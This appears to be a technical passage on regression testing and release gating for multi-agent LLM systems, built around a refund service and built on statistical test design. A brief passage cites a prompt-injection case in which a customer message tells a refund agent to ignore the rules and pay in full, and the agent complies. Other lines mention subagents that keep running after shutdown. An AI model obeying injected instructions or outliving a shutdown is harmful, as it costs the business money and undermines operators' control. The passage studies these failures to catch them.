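In one task, the group had to choose between the verdicts BETA and DELTA. Two independent reports supported BETA with a weight of 2 each. Two reports supported DELTA with a weight of 3 each, but both were copies of one news story, and a rule required such copies to be counted once. BETA should win by 4 to 3. With the rule broken, DELTA led by 6 to 4, but the group answered BETA because the aggregator detected the copies and discounted one itself.

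In Han's tests, 43 of 72 runs with a broken rule about which evidence to count still gave the right answer. The number rose to 58 when Han allowed the models longer outputs, because many of the failures had been answers cut off partway. Han also broke rules about delivering information, keeping shared records and carrying out decisions. All of those runs failed, but their design left no route to the right answer. The experiment shows that a group's correct answer can hide a broken rule, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in deployed systems.

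A hidden fault matters for regression testing because a later change may remove the behavior that compensates for it. Suppose a new intake agent stops passing on the condition about the bank card, but the payments agent happens to ask customers whether their card is valid. Every final-state check passes until someone shortens the payments agent's prompt and it stops asking. The shorter prompt then appears to have caused the early payments. Three continuations from the intake agent's handoff, with an oracle that checks both the handoff and the refund, would have exposed the missing condition earlier.

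### Assigning blame after a failure

Most tools for finding the cause of a failure use a language model to read the trace. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, tested this approach on 220 failed runs that experts had labelled. With full traces, the best method that only read them identified the right agent 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, its step accuracy fell to 17%. A trace should therefore include what each agent received as well as what it wrote. Letting the method rerun the system from suspected steps raised its step accuracy only to 33%.

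Newer models may do better, but benchmark scores are doubtful evidence of that. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on runs of a text-game agent with one planted error each, and it found the faulty step in 57% of them. A simple classifier based on word frequencies found the step in all 311 runs from the wording of the planted errors, although it looked at each step separately and so could not compare an agent's claim with earlier events.

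*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that reading a finished trace can't separate a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. Supporting a claim about the cause requires restoring the state before the suspected event, changing only that event in the history, and letting the agent continue.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies this kind of test to a refund. A customer's message contains an instruction to ignore the rules and pay in full. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call causes the harm, but the agent decided to pay one step earlier.

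Shah's method keeps everything before a chosen step, has the model redo that step and continue the run, and repeats this many times. If far fewer runs end badly, the step matters. However, redoing an early step also redoes every later one, so harmless early steps can appear to have caused the failure. Shah therefore attributes the failure to the latest step where redoing it still clearly changes the outcome, which is the last point where the run could have been saved.

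Some failures need two mistakes. Suppose a refund goes out early only if the intake agent omits the condition and the payments agent also fails to check the card, and each makes its mistake 30% of the time. In the failed run, both did. Redoing either step alone lowers the failure rate from 100% to 30%, a drop of 70 points. The two drops add up to 140 points, yet redoing both steps lowers the rate only to 9%, a drop of 91. Shah divides the blame with the *Shapley value*, which averages each step's effect over the possible orders of redoing them:

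$$\phi = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-0.3)+(0.3-0.09)\big] = 0.455$$

Each step gets half of the 91 points. In a synthetic case with the same total, Shah's software estimated the two shares at 0.44 and 0.45. Shah tested the method's accuracy only on synthetic cases, so how accurate it is on real agents is unknown.

Even a perfect method may find no single cause for a failure. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an orchestrator that told a web-browsing agent to click on something that didn't exist. The agent clicked on something unrelated and did not report the problem. Ma and colleagues also reviewed 29 failures from an established benchmark and considered the official answer about the cause uncertain in 14.

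One approach treats the suspected cause of a failure as a guess to test. Software edits a message or plan at the suspected point, keeps everything before it, and reruns the rest. This turned 18% of failures into successes on one set of tasks and 28% on another.

Some of those successes could be luck, because any continuation gives the models another chance. Luan and colleagues controlled for this. One intervention at a suspicious step repaired 20.2% of their failures, compared with 3.7% for one at a random step and 6.9% for up to three full reruns. A repair still doesn't prove that the edited step was the only cause. In the refund service, a better summary or a more careful payments agent could each prevent the early payment. If the evidence points to a newly replaced agent, the team can then separate the effect of its decisions from that of its wording.

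### Checking that a replay matches the original

All these methods assume that the replay starts from the same state as the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment whose tools failed at random, with fixed code in place of a model. They saved 24 states and continued from an exact copy of each. Of the 24 replays, 9 differed from the live run when tools failed 5% of the time, and 20 differed when tools failed 20% of the time.

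The saved copies had left out the random number generator's state. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored it, every replay matched the original run. Five replays of the same copy had always agreed with one another, so a team that compared replays only with each other would have missed the problem.

*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. With the documented settings, 42 replays matched the original in printed output, database changes and test results. Most of the mismatches were trivial, such as a different expiry time for a login, and only four replays were known to have left different data behind. Resetting the random number generator before each step raised the number of matches to 68.

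Replays that pass every check can still behave differently afterward. Liu and Lu replayed one run in two ways, and both replays passed. To each replay they then added the same short program, which logged out and tried to use an earlier login. The login worked in one replay and failed in the other.

The refund team should therefore replay a recording with no changes before using it in tests. If that replay doesn't match the original run, a later difference may not be caused by the new code.

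### What a stub hides

A faithful replay can still miss a regression. In the earlier example, the new policy agent makes better decisions but writes them up in a style that the payments agent often misreads. Suppose the team has recorded many requests from the baseline and keeps only those in which the intake agent and the old policy agent did their work correctly. It could test the new system in three ways, always starting from the recorded intake summaries:

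| Policy agent | Payments agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded decisions from the old version | Live | 95% of payments correct |
| New version, live | Recorded payments | 97% of decisions correct |
| New version, live | Live | 82.5% of refunds correct |

The first two results look fine, as the component tests did. The new summaries reach the payments agent only in the last test. With both agents live, the baseline would score 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, so the new system is nearly 8 points worse.

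A stub hides every regression that would pass through it, so a team can safely replay the steps before a change from the record but should run live the changed component and everything it can affect. If the team changes the intake agent, which comes first, there is no earlier agent's work to replay and the test becomes a full chain test. The same happens early in groups whose agents send messages back and forth.

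The rule also applies to tools. If the payments agent asks to refund 4,000 and the stubbed payment tool returns its recorded reply, "40 refunded", the agent bases its next step on a refund that didn't happen. A simulated payment tool avoids this by working out its reply from the request.

Recordings are especially attractive when a team wants to try a new model, because the team can compare it with the old one without running the tools again. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a "mock replay" that gives the new model the tool outputs from past investigations and checks whether it reaches the same verdicts. This works as long as the new model requests the same information as the old one.

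A recording often stops matching the run once one part is changed. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) stopped coding agents 30% of the way through a task, rebuilt their files and let a different model continue. The new model's first action differed from the recorded one in about three-quarters of cases, and on average only 3% to 8% of the remaining recorded steps still applied. Some of that was ordinary variation, since even when the same model continued, the figure was 27% for one model and 74% for the other.

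Gonuguntla also used the new model's own earlier run on the same task to predict the result of each switch. The prediction was wrong in all five cases where either it or the real result was a success. The models were small and solved at most 3% of the tasks, so the evidence is limited to these five cases. The experiment used single agents, whereas in a delegation chain a changed action can also alter what other agents read.

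The choice of test therefore depends on what the team wants to know:

| Question | Suitable test | What runs live |
|---|---|---|
| Does the harness handle this reply correctly? | Stubbed model with assertions on the trace | The harness |
| Does this fix hold for the recorded failure? | Cut-point replay | The fixed part and anything it can affect |
| Which part caused the change? | Several continuations of one frozen history | Everything after the freeze |
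| Does the new system still work as a whole? | Live chain test | Every agent |

Replays take little enough compute to run after most edits, but only a live chain test can answer the last question. In a live test, every agent responds to the others' current output, and the test can include requests that were not in the baseline.

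## Telling a regression from random variation

A live chain test can show how a changed system behaves, but its result varies from run to run. In the earlier example, the refund service succeeds on 85.7% of requests with the old policy agent and 78.3% with the new one. Suppose the team doesn't know these rates and runs a request once on each version. Both runs end the same way 70% of the time. The new version looks worse 19% of the time and better 11% of the time, so the team learns very little from the comparison.

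### How much scores move when nothing changes

A score from a whole test suite is steadier than a single result, but it still varies between identical runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from open-source software. They ran it ten times on each of 12 combinations of model, harness and sampling setting, for a total of 60,000 task runs. Within each combination, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and turning off random sampling didn't remove the variation.

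Small differences grow as a run continues. In one pair of runs with random sampling off, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens. In the first, it then wrote that it would search for a particular class, looked in a single file, and put its patch in the wrong place. In the second, it wrote that it would check the source code, searched a whole directory, and fixed the bug. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer runs to vary more, which would be a problem for testing delegation chains, although they tested only single agents.

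Many tasks pass on some attempts and fail on others, even when the agent hasn't changed. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on average. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so about 37% of the tasks both passed and failed. If one of those tasks passes on the baseline and fails on the new version, the difference may be random variation.

An average can also depend heavily on one task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes one setup that led another by an average of 0.054 on a family of tasks, with a lead of 0.300 on a single task. It also warns against picking the best run after seeing the results, because this makes luck look like improvement.

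### A margin and three verdicts

Let *p*_b be the baseline's true success rate and *p*_c the changed version's. The team chooses a margin *m*, the largest drop it is willing to ignore, before it runs any tests. The changed version has regressed if:

$$p_c < p_b - m$$

Nobody can observe the true rates, so the team has to judge from a limited number of runs. *AgentAssay* gives three possible verdicts:

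- *Fail* if the observed drop is at least the margin, and a drop that large would be unlikely (less than 5%, say) if the versions were equally good.
- *Pass* if the evidence for a drop is weaker than that, and the team made enough runs to have had a good chance of detecting one.
- *Inconclusive* in every other case.

Suppose the refund team runs each version 50 times and sees 43 successes with the old one and 39 with the new one. If the versions were equally good, a drop at least this large would occur about 15% of the time, so the evidence is too weak to fail the new version. But with only 50 runs each, the test had only about a 25% chance of detecting the real drop, so passing the new version would be unjustified too.

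*AgentAssay* also offers a Bayesian calculation, which estimates the probability that the new version is worse. If the team starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, that probability is about 84% given these results. This is easier to interpret than the 15%, but it is still below the 95% that *AgentAssay* would require for a fail.

The number of runs can change the verdict even when the observed success rate stays the same. Suppose a team tests a version against a fixed requirement of 85% and sees 90% of runs succeed. After 50 runs, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate goes from about 79% to 96%, and after 100 runs from about 83% to 94%. Both results are inconclusive because the intervals include 85%. After 200 runs, the interval starts just above 85%, and the version passes.

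### How many runs the refund service needs

The team wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting the fall from 85.7% to 78.3%. *AgentAssay* uses a standard formula for the number of runs of each version:

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\big[p_b(1-p_b)+p_c(1-p_c)\big]}{(p_b-p_c)^2}$$

Here *α* is the chance of a false alarm and *β* is the chance of missing the drop. The *z* values come from the normal distribution and grow as the team sets *α* and *β* lower.

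1. For a one-sided 5% error, *z* is 1.645. For 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detection, it is 1.282. Their sum squared is 8.564.
2. The chance variation in the two versions' results is 0.857 × 0.143 + 0.783 × 0.217 = 0.292.
3. The drop is 0.0741, and its square is 0.00549.
4. The result is 8.564 × 0.292 / 0.00549 = 455.5, so the team needs 456 runs of each version, or 912 in all.

Smaller drops need far more runs because the drop is squared. With the same error limits and a baseline of 90%, the numbers are:

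| Success rate falls from 90% to | Runs of each version |
|---|---|
| 70% | 65 |
| 80% | 215 |
| 85% | 746 |
| 88% | 4,188 |

*AgentAssay* combines this formula with the margin incorrectly. The paper says that, given enough runs, its rule will detect a drop exactly as large as the margin with 90% probability. But if the true drop is 7.4 points and the rule requires an observed drop of at least 7.4, the observed drop will fall short about half the time by chance. The team should set a margin smaller than the drop it wants to detect. A margin of 3 points would not make the drop harder to detect here, because with 456 runs of each version the observed drop must already reach about 4.2 points to be statistically significant.

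The team can often manage with fewer runs by sending the same varied set of requests to both versions. Some requests are hard for any version and others are easy, and a paired comparison cancels out that difference. Suppose the team tries 200 requests once on each version:

| | New version succeeds | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version succeeds | 150 | 20 |
| Old version fails | 10 | 20 |

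*McNemar's test* uses only the 30 requests on which the versions disagree. If the versions were equally good, a split of at least 20 to 10 against the new one would happen 4.9% of the time, just under the 5% limit. An ordinary comparison of 170 successes with 160 gives about 9%, which isn't significant.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares the two approaches on 40 pairs of language models. The paired test needed fewer samples in every case, by a median factor of 2.15. At that ratio, the refund team would need about 212 requests instead of 456. Pairing doesn't reduce the number needed if the team repeats one request many times, because there are no differences between requests to cancel out.

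### False alarms across a whole suite

A suite with many scenarios gives chance many opportunities. If a team tests 50 independent scenarios, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and nothing has got worse, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

$$1-0.95^{50} = 0.923$$

The team can expect two or three false alarms each time it runs the suite. If it followed *AgentAssay*'s rule, under which a single failed scenario fails the suite, it would reject nearly every harmless change.

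The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 50 scenarios, the team flags a regression only when a scenario's result would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time. This keeps the risk of any false alarm in the suite to 5%, but it makes real regressions harder to detect. With 456 runs of each version, the chance of detecting the refund service's drop falls from 90% to about 44%. To get back to 90%, the team would need 1,017 runs of each version.

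*AgentAssay* uses the *Holm correction*, which protects against false alarms as well as the Bonferroni correction does and detects slightly more regressions. It tests the results in order, starting with the one least likely to be chance, and relaxes the limit each time a result falls below it. Suppose three scenarios have probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.30. The limits are 0.05/3 (about 0.0167), 0.05/2 and 0.05, so the first two count as regressions. Bonferroni would apply the first limit to all three and miss the second regression. With 50 scenarios and only one real regression, the two corrections are equally strict.

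Retesting often takes fewer runs. The team can test every scenario at the 5% level, then repeat only the ones that raised an alarm, using fresh runs of both versions and ignoring the old results. A false alarm must now happen twice, so its probability is 0.25% per scenario, and the chance of at least one across all 50 is about 12%. This is a weaker guarantee than Holm's, but the team doubles its runs for only a few scenarios. If each test has a 90% chance of detecting a real drop, the chance that both detect it is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

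### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

Fixing the number of runs in advance wastes runs when the result becomes clear early. The *sequential probability ratio test*, which Abraham Wald developed for such cases, evaluates the accumulated results after every run and ends testing once the evidence is strong enough to decide.

Suppose a team wants to know whether a version still succeeds on 90% of requests or has fallen to 80%. It keeps a running score. Each result adds the logarithm of its probability at 80% divided by its probability at 90%:

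$$\text{success: } \ln\frac{0.8}{0.9} = -0.118 \qquad\qquad \text{failure: } \ln\frac{0.2}{0.1} = +0.693$$

With a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of a miss, the version passes when the score falls to −2.25 and fails when it rises to +2.89. Each failure raises the score about six times as much as a success lowers it. Twenty successes in a row are enough to pass the version, and five failures in a row to fail it.

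A test with a fixed number of runs needs about 102 to meet the same error limits. The sequential test needs about 54 on average if the true rate is 90% or 80%, and about 78 if it is 85%, where the evidence favors neither rate. *AgentAssay* gives 34 for the 80% case, but its own formula produces 54.

This test assumes a known success rate for the baseline, but the team usually has only an estimate. A result of 90 successes in 100 runs is consistent with any true rate from about 83% to 94%. If the true rate is 85%, the test may flag a new version as a regression even though the old version fails just as often.

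Checking an ordinary significance test repeatedly and stopping when its p-value first falls below 5% raises the false-alarm rate above 5%, because each check is another chance for a false alarm. *CELEUS* (2026) notes that ordinary confidence intervals may fail when someone monitors them and uses the results to decide when to stop. Methods that remain valid no matter when the team stops are called *anytime-valid*.

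*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses one such method, based on *e-values*. An e-value works like the winnings from a bet that the new version is worse. Suppose the refund team sends each request to both versions and ignores requests on which they agree. The team starts with a stake of 1, multiplying it by 1.25 whenever only the new version fails and by 0.75 whenever only the old version fails. If the new version is no worse, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20.

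In the refund example, the stake would reach 20 after about 330 pairs of runs on average, compared with 456 for the fixed test. The team doesn't need to know the baseline's rate and can stop at any time. However, this bet can only raise an alarm, so the team still needs a limit on the number of runs and a rule for passing a version that reaches that limit.

Stopping rules also assume that the system stays the same during the test. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which presents a Bayesian rule, warns that the decision can be invalid if the model drifts partway through. A team can reduce this risk by alternating runs of the old and new versions, so that a change by the model's provider affects both.

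### What AgentAssay's experiments found

*AgentAssay* combines sequential testing with several other ways to save runs. Its experiments covered five models and three scenarios (online shopping, customer support and writing code) in 7,605 trials. Part of the work compared testing methods on four of the models:

| Method | Average runs per check | Reported detection power |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 100 | 0% |
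| Sequential test | 22 | 0% |
| Sequential test with behavioural fingerprints | 20.3 | 86% |
| Full system, including recorded traces | 0 | 94% |

The sequential test used 78% fewer runs than the fixed one, but this is a best case. Every agent in the comparison succeeded on every run, so every sequential test stopped after 22 runs. An agent that sometimes fails would need more runs.

A *behavioural fingerprint* is a list of numbers that summarizes a trace. *AgentAssay* uses 14, which cover how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, how long its answer was, whether it recovered from errors, and what the run cost. The software averages the fingerprints for each version and compares the averages with a statistic called *Hotelling's T²*:

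$$T^2 = \frac{n_b\,n_c}{n_b+n_c}\,(\bar f_b-\bar f_c)^{\top} S^{-1} (\bar f_b-\bar f_c)$$

In this formula, *f̄*_b and *f̄*_c are the average fingerprints, *n*_b and *n*_c are the numbers of runs, and *S* measures how much the fingerprints vary within a version. A difference in a measurement counts for more if that measurement is usually stable. Each run supplies 14 measurements instead of a single pass or fail, so the test can detect some changes with fewer runs.

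The comparison of 86% with zero is weak evidence about detecting regressions. Success rates stayed at 100%, so pass-or-fail tests had no drop to detect. The 86% is the share of checks that reported a difference in behaviour. Nobody can tell how many of those differences were harmful, because the paper leaves experiments with deliberately planted regressions for later. Elsewhere, the paper gives 79% and 80% for the same method.

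An agent can behave differently, for example by making one lookup instead of two, without performing worse. *T²* also doesn't show the direction of a change, so an agent that starts making fewer errors can score as high as one that starts making more.

Fingerprints can also miss a real regression. If the new policy agent's summaries are about as long as the old ones and the agents call the same tools, the fingerprints may barely change while the success rate falls by 7.4 points. A changed fingerprint is a good reason to read traces, but the team still needs an oracle to decide whether the new behaviour is worse.

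A team that uses fingerprints should first compare the baseline with itself, using two separate batches of runs. If the test often reports a difference between these batches, a reported difference between the baseline and a new version is weak evidence of a regression.

### What repeated runs cost

*AgentAssay* estimates that checking 50 scenarios for a regression would cost $25,000 to $75,000. The calculation assumes 100 runs per scenario at $5 to $15 each. Its own experiments were far cheaper, at $227 in total, because their trials averaged only about 100 to 560 tokens. Another example in the paper assumes $0.15 per run. The price of a run therefore makes an enormous difference:

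| Price of one run | 50 scenarios, 100 runs each | One refund request, 456 runs |
|---|---|---|
| $0.003 (the average in *AgentAssay*'s comparison of methods) | $15 | $1.37 |
| $0.15 | $750 | $68 |
| $5 | $25,000 | $2,280 |
| $15 | $75,000 | $6,840 |

These amounts cover only the new version, on the assumption that the team already has baseline results. They may also be too low. *AgentAssay* says about 100 runs are enough to detect a 10-point drop, but by its formula for comparing two versions, detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes 215 runs of each version.

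The paper combines its methods to reduce the expense. In its example, this cuts the cost of a check from $750 to $11.10. Of 50 scenarios, 35 need no new runs, and each of the other 15 gets four runs on the real model and 14 on a cheaper one at $0.01 per run. The paper says that the error limits stay the same, which is hard to believe. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time passes all four runs 41% of the time, so most of the evidence would have to come from the cheaper model or from fingerprints.

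A cheaper model is a particularly poor substitute when testing a delegation chain. The refund service regresses because the specific model used as its payments agent misreads the new summaries. If the team tests with a different model in that role, the problem may disappear or a different one may appear.

### Why old traces can't test a new version

*AgentAssay* reports that its full system achieves 94% detection power with no new runs by analysing recorded traces. But traces of the old policy agent contain only that agent's summaries, so they don't show how the payments agent will read the new agent's summaries.

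*AgentAssay* acknowledges this elsewhere, in its theorem about recorded traces. Under that theorem, detecting a regression generally requires runs of the new version, and only the baseline traces can come from storage. If traces of the new version already exist, either someone has paid for those runs or customers have used the untested version. Replaying a recording with one part changed can save only some of the model calls.

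Reusing the baseline's results halves the number of new runs, but it is safe only if nothing except the prompt has changed since the team recorded them. If the model's provider has updated an endpoint since then, the team will mistake the effects of that update for effects of the new prompt. A small batch of fresh baseline runs would reveal a large shift, though not a small one.

A team can also use old traces to measure coverage or to check whether the baseline already broke a new rule. The traces show which requests reached which agents, which helps the team choose its tests.

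### Choosing which tests to run after a change

If the refund team changes only the payments agent, it can skip most requests that end with the policy agent refusing a refund. A change to the intake agent can affect any request, so the team can't skip any group. Running fewer tests also reduces false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten tests have a 40% chance of producing at least one, compared with 92% for 50 tests.

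*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a compact, fixed suite of tests built from core workflows and past failures. The suite runs automatically when the model, prompts or document ranking changes, and after major updates to the documents. Its checks flag broken constraints, such as a new factual error or a weaker refusal, but not harmless changes in wording.

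For the remaining tests, *CASPER* describes a way to find the affected areas without running everything. It divides a suite into groups of related cases, which it calls slices, and samples each one:

1. **Group the cases.** The software extracts ten measurements from the baseline's logs, such as how much of a run the agent spent on testing and how often those tests failed. It then searches for groups whose cases have similar measurements and nearly all passed or nearly all failed.
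2. **Sample each group.** After a change, the new version runs between one and four cases from every group.
3. **Rank the groups.** Models trained on earlier changes predict which groups have got worse, and the team examines those first.

The researchers tried this on a coding agent and the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, which they divided into 52 or 60 groups. They tested two changes of model and two of prompt:

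| Change | Bugs fixed before | Bugs fixed after | Groups with more failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| New instructions for submitting work | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| New format for issuing commands | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

The new command format raised the overall score by almost 25 points, but a fifth of the groups had more failures than before. A team that looked only at the overall score would not have known to check those groups.

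*CASPER* beat random order by 8% to 49% on a measure of how quickly a team working down the list of groups would find the worse ones. It generally did better with more samples per group.

The advantage is smaller than it looks. Taking four samples from each of 52 groups requires 208 runs of the new version, over 40% of the suite, while ordering the groups at random requires none. The researchers also counted a group as worse if it had even one more failure than before, apparently from one run per case. They turned off the model's random sampling, but Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores on the same benchmark vary even then.

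The way *CASPER* forms its groups makes this problem worse. If every case in a group passed on the baseline, the next run can only match that result or fall below it, even if nothing has changed. Some of the groups in the table may therefore have scored lower by chance. Running the unchanged baseline a second time would show how many groups drop without any change to the system.

*CASPER* hasn't been shown to work on delegation chains. Its measurements are specific to fixing software, so the refund team would need its own, such as how many handoffs a request took. The team could still use the basic idea by sampling separately from requests with payment conditions, requests with several items and requests near the refund deadline. If one group looks worse, the team can use most of its remaining runs on that group.

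### Rare and severe failures

Adding runs is a poor way to find failures that are rare and serious. Suppose the refund service sends one customer in 1,000 another customer's address. The 456 runs used to detect the drop in success rate would miss this failure 63% of the time. The team would need 2,995 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and about 25,650 runs of each version to detect a doubling of the rate from 0.1% to 0.2%.

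Now suppose the mistake happens only when two customers have the same name. That is true of 1% of requests, and the service gets 10% of those wrong. The team can write tests in which the names always match:

| Goal | Ordinary requests | Requests with matching names |
|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once | 2,995 runs | 29 runs |
| 90% chance of detecting that its rate has doubled | about 25,650 runs of each version | 215 runs of each version |

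Severe failures also need their own scores. In *RADE* (2026), Abbas, Hassani and Awad point out that a single accuracy figure counts minor and severe errors equally. They separate failures whose cost a company can reasonably estimate, such as a refund issued by mistake, from those whose cost it can't, such as disclosing sensitive personal data. They set a hard limit on the probability of the second type, and a better average can't make up for exceeding it. Choosing how strict to make that limit is part of the decision to release a system.

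Targeted tests don't measure how often customers will encounter a failure. A 10% failure rate on matching names is a 0.1% rate overall only if 1% of requests involve matching names, and the team has to get that share from real traffic.

Targeted tests also depend on someone suspecting the right situation. A tester who finds one privacy mistake will naturally try similar requests next, which breaks the assumptions of an ordinary significance test. The e-value methods in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* let a tester choose each case based on earlier results while still controlling the risk of a false alarm.

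## Deciding whether a changed system may be released

A statistical verdict applies only to the system that the team ran. Before *promotion*, which means moving a changed system from testing to real use, the team has to make sure that customers will get the system it tested and decide how much evidence is enough.

### Versioning the whole configuration

The *candidate* is the exact combination of parts that the team proposes to release. For the refund service, a record of it would cover at least the following:

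| Part | What to record |
|---|---|
| Models | The provider, dated snapshot and reasoning setting for each of the three agents |
| Prompts | A hash of each agent's instructions and of any template for summaries |
| Tools | The version of each tool, including the description that the agent reads |
| Permissions | Which agent may call which tool, and limits such as the largest refund |
| Routing | The order of the agents, and the rule that ends a case when the shop owes nothing |
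| Stored text | The refund rules, and any notes or skills that the agents have saved |

Changing any entry creates a new release candidate, because the agents read one another's output. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) that a team that rewords a prompt or adds a tool is "effectively testing a different agent". They suggest trying several prompt wordings with the same meaning to see whether the group's behaviour depends on the wording.

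If each of the three agents can use an old or new model and an old or new prompt, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible systems, and testing one provides little evidence about the other 63.

This also makes it risky to undo only part of a release. Suppose the team releases a new policy agent and, a month later, rewrites the payments agent's prompt to suit the new agent's summaries. If the team then restores only the old policy agent, customers get a combination that nobody has tested. The team should return to a complete earlier configuration or treat the mixture as another release candidate.

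A request may also still be open when a new version is released. The customer with the broken kettle may take a week to confirm a new bank card, and the payments agent may change in the meantime. The new payments agent would then finish a case that the old policy agent had written up. The team can let the old version finish its open cases, or include some half-finished cases in the chain tests.

When an agent's spending limit is lowered, the new limit should take effect at once, even in cases that began under the old version. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer who cuts a purchasing agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal for more than $10,000.

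### The stages of a release

A careful release goes through seven steps:

1. Record the change. The team compares the candidate's record with the baseline's and explains every difference, including any it did not intend.
2. Find the chains that the change can reach, and choose tests for them.
3. Run the component tests. If they fail, the team discards or repairs the candidate, and customers never notice.
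4. Run live chain tests of the candidate and the baseline. The way back is the same.
5. Mirror real traffic. The candidate receives copies of customers' requests, but only the baseline's replies reach them. The team can switch the copying off at any time.
6. Give the candidate a small share of customers. To go back, the team sends new requests to the baseline and has a person check the candidate's open cases.
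7. Widen the release in steps, keeping the baseline ready to take over.

Parts of this sequence are standard advice. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP01 Design multi-layered testing frameworks* recommends adding mirrored traffic on top of the usual test pyramid and blocking the release if any layer fails. The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues recommends simulation, isolated tests under realistic constraints, a limited pilot, and full release with monitoring. Neither document measures how many regressions its sequence catches.

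For the second step, *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes an automatically updated inventory of a bank's agents. It records each agent's model version, tools, prompt hash and the agents it depends on. When one agent fails its validation, the software blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or indirectly. In a simulation with 17 agents, one failure blocked the 6 agents that depended on the failed one and left the other 10 running. This result follows from the blocking rule itself, so it doesn't show that a real inventory would list every dependency. For example, two agents that share a memory store can affect each other without any declared link.

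Mirrored traffic has two limits that matter for delegation chains. First, the candidate needs a simulated payment tool, or the shop would pay some refunds twice. Second, customers answer only the baseline's messages, so if the candidate asks whether the new bank card has arrived, nobody replies and the rest of that conversation goes untested.

Rolling back a release can be harder than redirecting traffic to the previous version. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues warn that subagents may keep running after someone stops the orchestrator that started them. They recommend that a shutdown signal pass down to every subagent, and that each agent have a time limit in case the signal fails.

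### The new policy agent

In the refund example, the candidate's record differs from the baseline's only in the policy agent's model and prompt. This change can affect the payments agent but not the intake agent. When the shop refuses a refund, the change can also affect the customer directly.

The candidate passes its component tests. The team then runs 456 live chain tests of each version, which gives a 90% chance of detecting the fall from 85.7% to 78.3%. If the team detects the fall, it stops the release, restores the old style of summary and keeps the better decisions, which should bring the success rate to 87.5%. This is a new candidate, so it starts again at the first step. Confirming that it beats the baseline by 1.8 points would take about 6,100 runs of each version, so the team would do better to test only whether it is worse than the baseline by more than the margin the team chose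 in advance.

The chain tests still have a one-in-ten chance of missing the original regression. Suppose the shop handles 1,000 refund requests a day and gives 5% of them to the faulty candidate. Because the team has plenty of baseline results, it needs only about 275 requests on the candidate to detect the drop with the same error limits. Collecting them takes five and a half days and causes about 20 more failed refunds than the baseline would. An immediate full release would cause about 74 extra failures every day.

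This calculation assumes that the team can tell which live refunds failed. The team knows what should happen in a test because it wrote the request, but with real customers someone has to work that out from the trace or wait for a complaint.

### A release gate over 38 runs

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) contains the most detailed record of an automated release decision. The system was an eight-agent assistant for marketing analysis that the company had not yet released to customers. Over four weeks and more than 20 internal releases, each merge of new code started a test run. The main suite grew from 59 to 133 scenarios.

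The gate used five measures:

| Measure | Needed for promotion | Result over 38 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a detected fault | at least 80% | 91.5% to 100% |
| Context kept across a research conversation | at least 90% | always 100% |
| Response time that 95% of replies beat | under 15 seconds | 8.0 to 14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | at least 95% | 96% to 100% |
| Answers that cite a source when they need one | at least 80% | 50% to 100% |

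The gate automatically promoted any build that met all five thresholds. If any measure fell below 70% of its target, the gate marked the build for rollback. It marked all other builds as "hold" for a person to examine.

The gate promoted 36 builds, graded 2 for rollback and held none. The 2 graded for rollback came from the first two runs, in which every task succeeded but only 50% of the answers that needed a source had one. When Maiorano recalculated the decisions without the citation measure, both builds passed, which supports measuring more than task success. But the other four measures never fell below their thresholds, so the study can't show whether they would catch a bad build.

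It also does not show the gate catching a regression. No build had been accepted before the two failures, and the gate compared each build with fixed thresholds rather than with the previous build. Earlier testing had put the normal success rate at 92% to 95%, so a build could lose more than ten points and still meet the 80% threshold. The refund service's faulty candidate would have a true success rate below that threshold, but in a test of 133 scenarios it would still pass by chance about three times in ten.

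Measured success also fell gradually over the four weeks. Maiorano attributes this to harder scenarios, which is plausible, but the suite and the system changed at the same time. Running an old build on the new scenarios would have separated the effects of the two changes.

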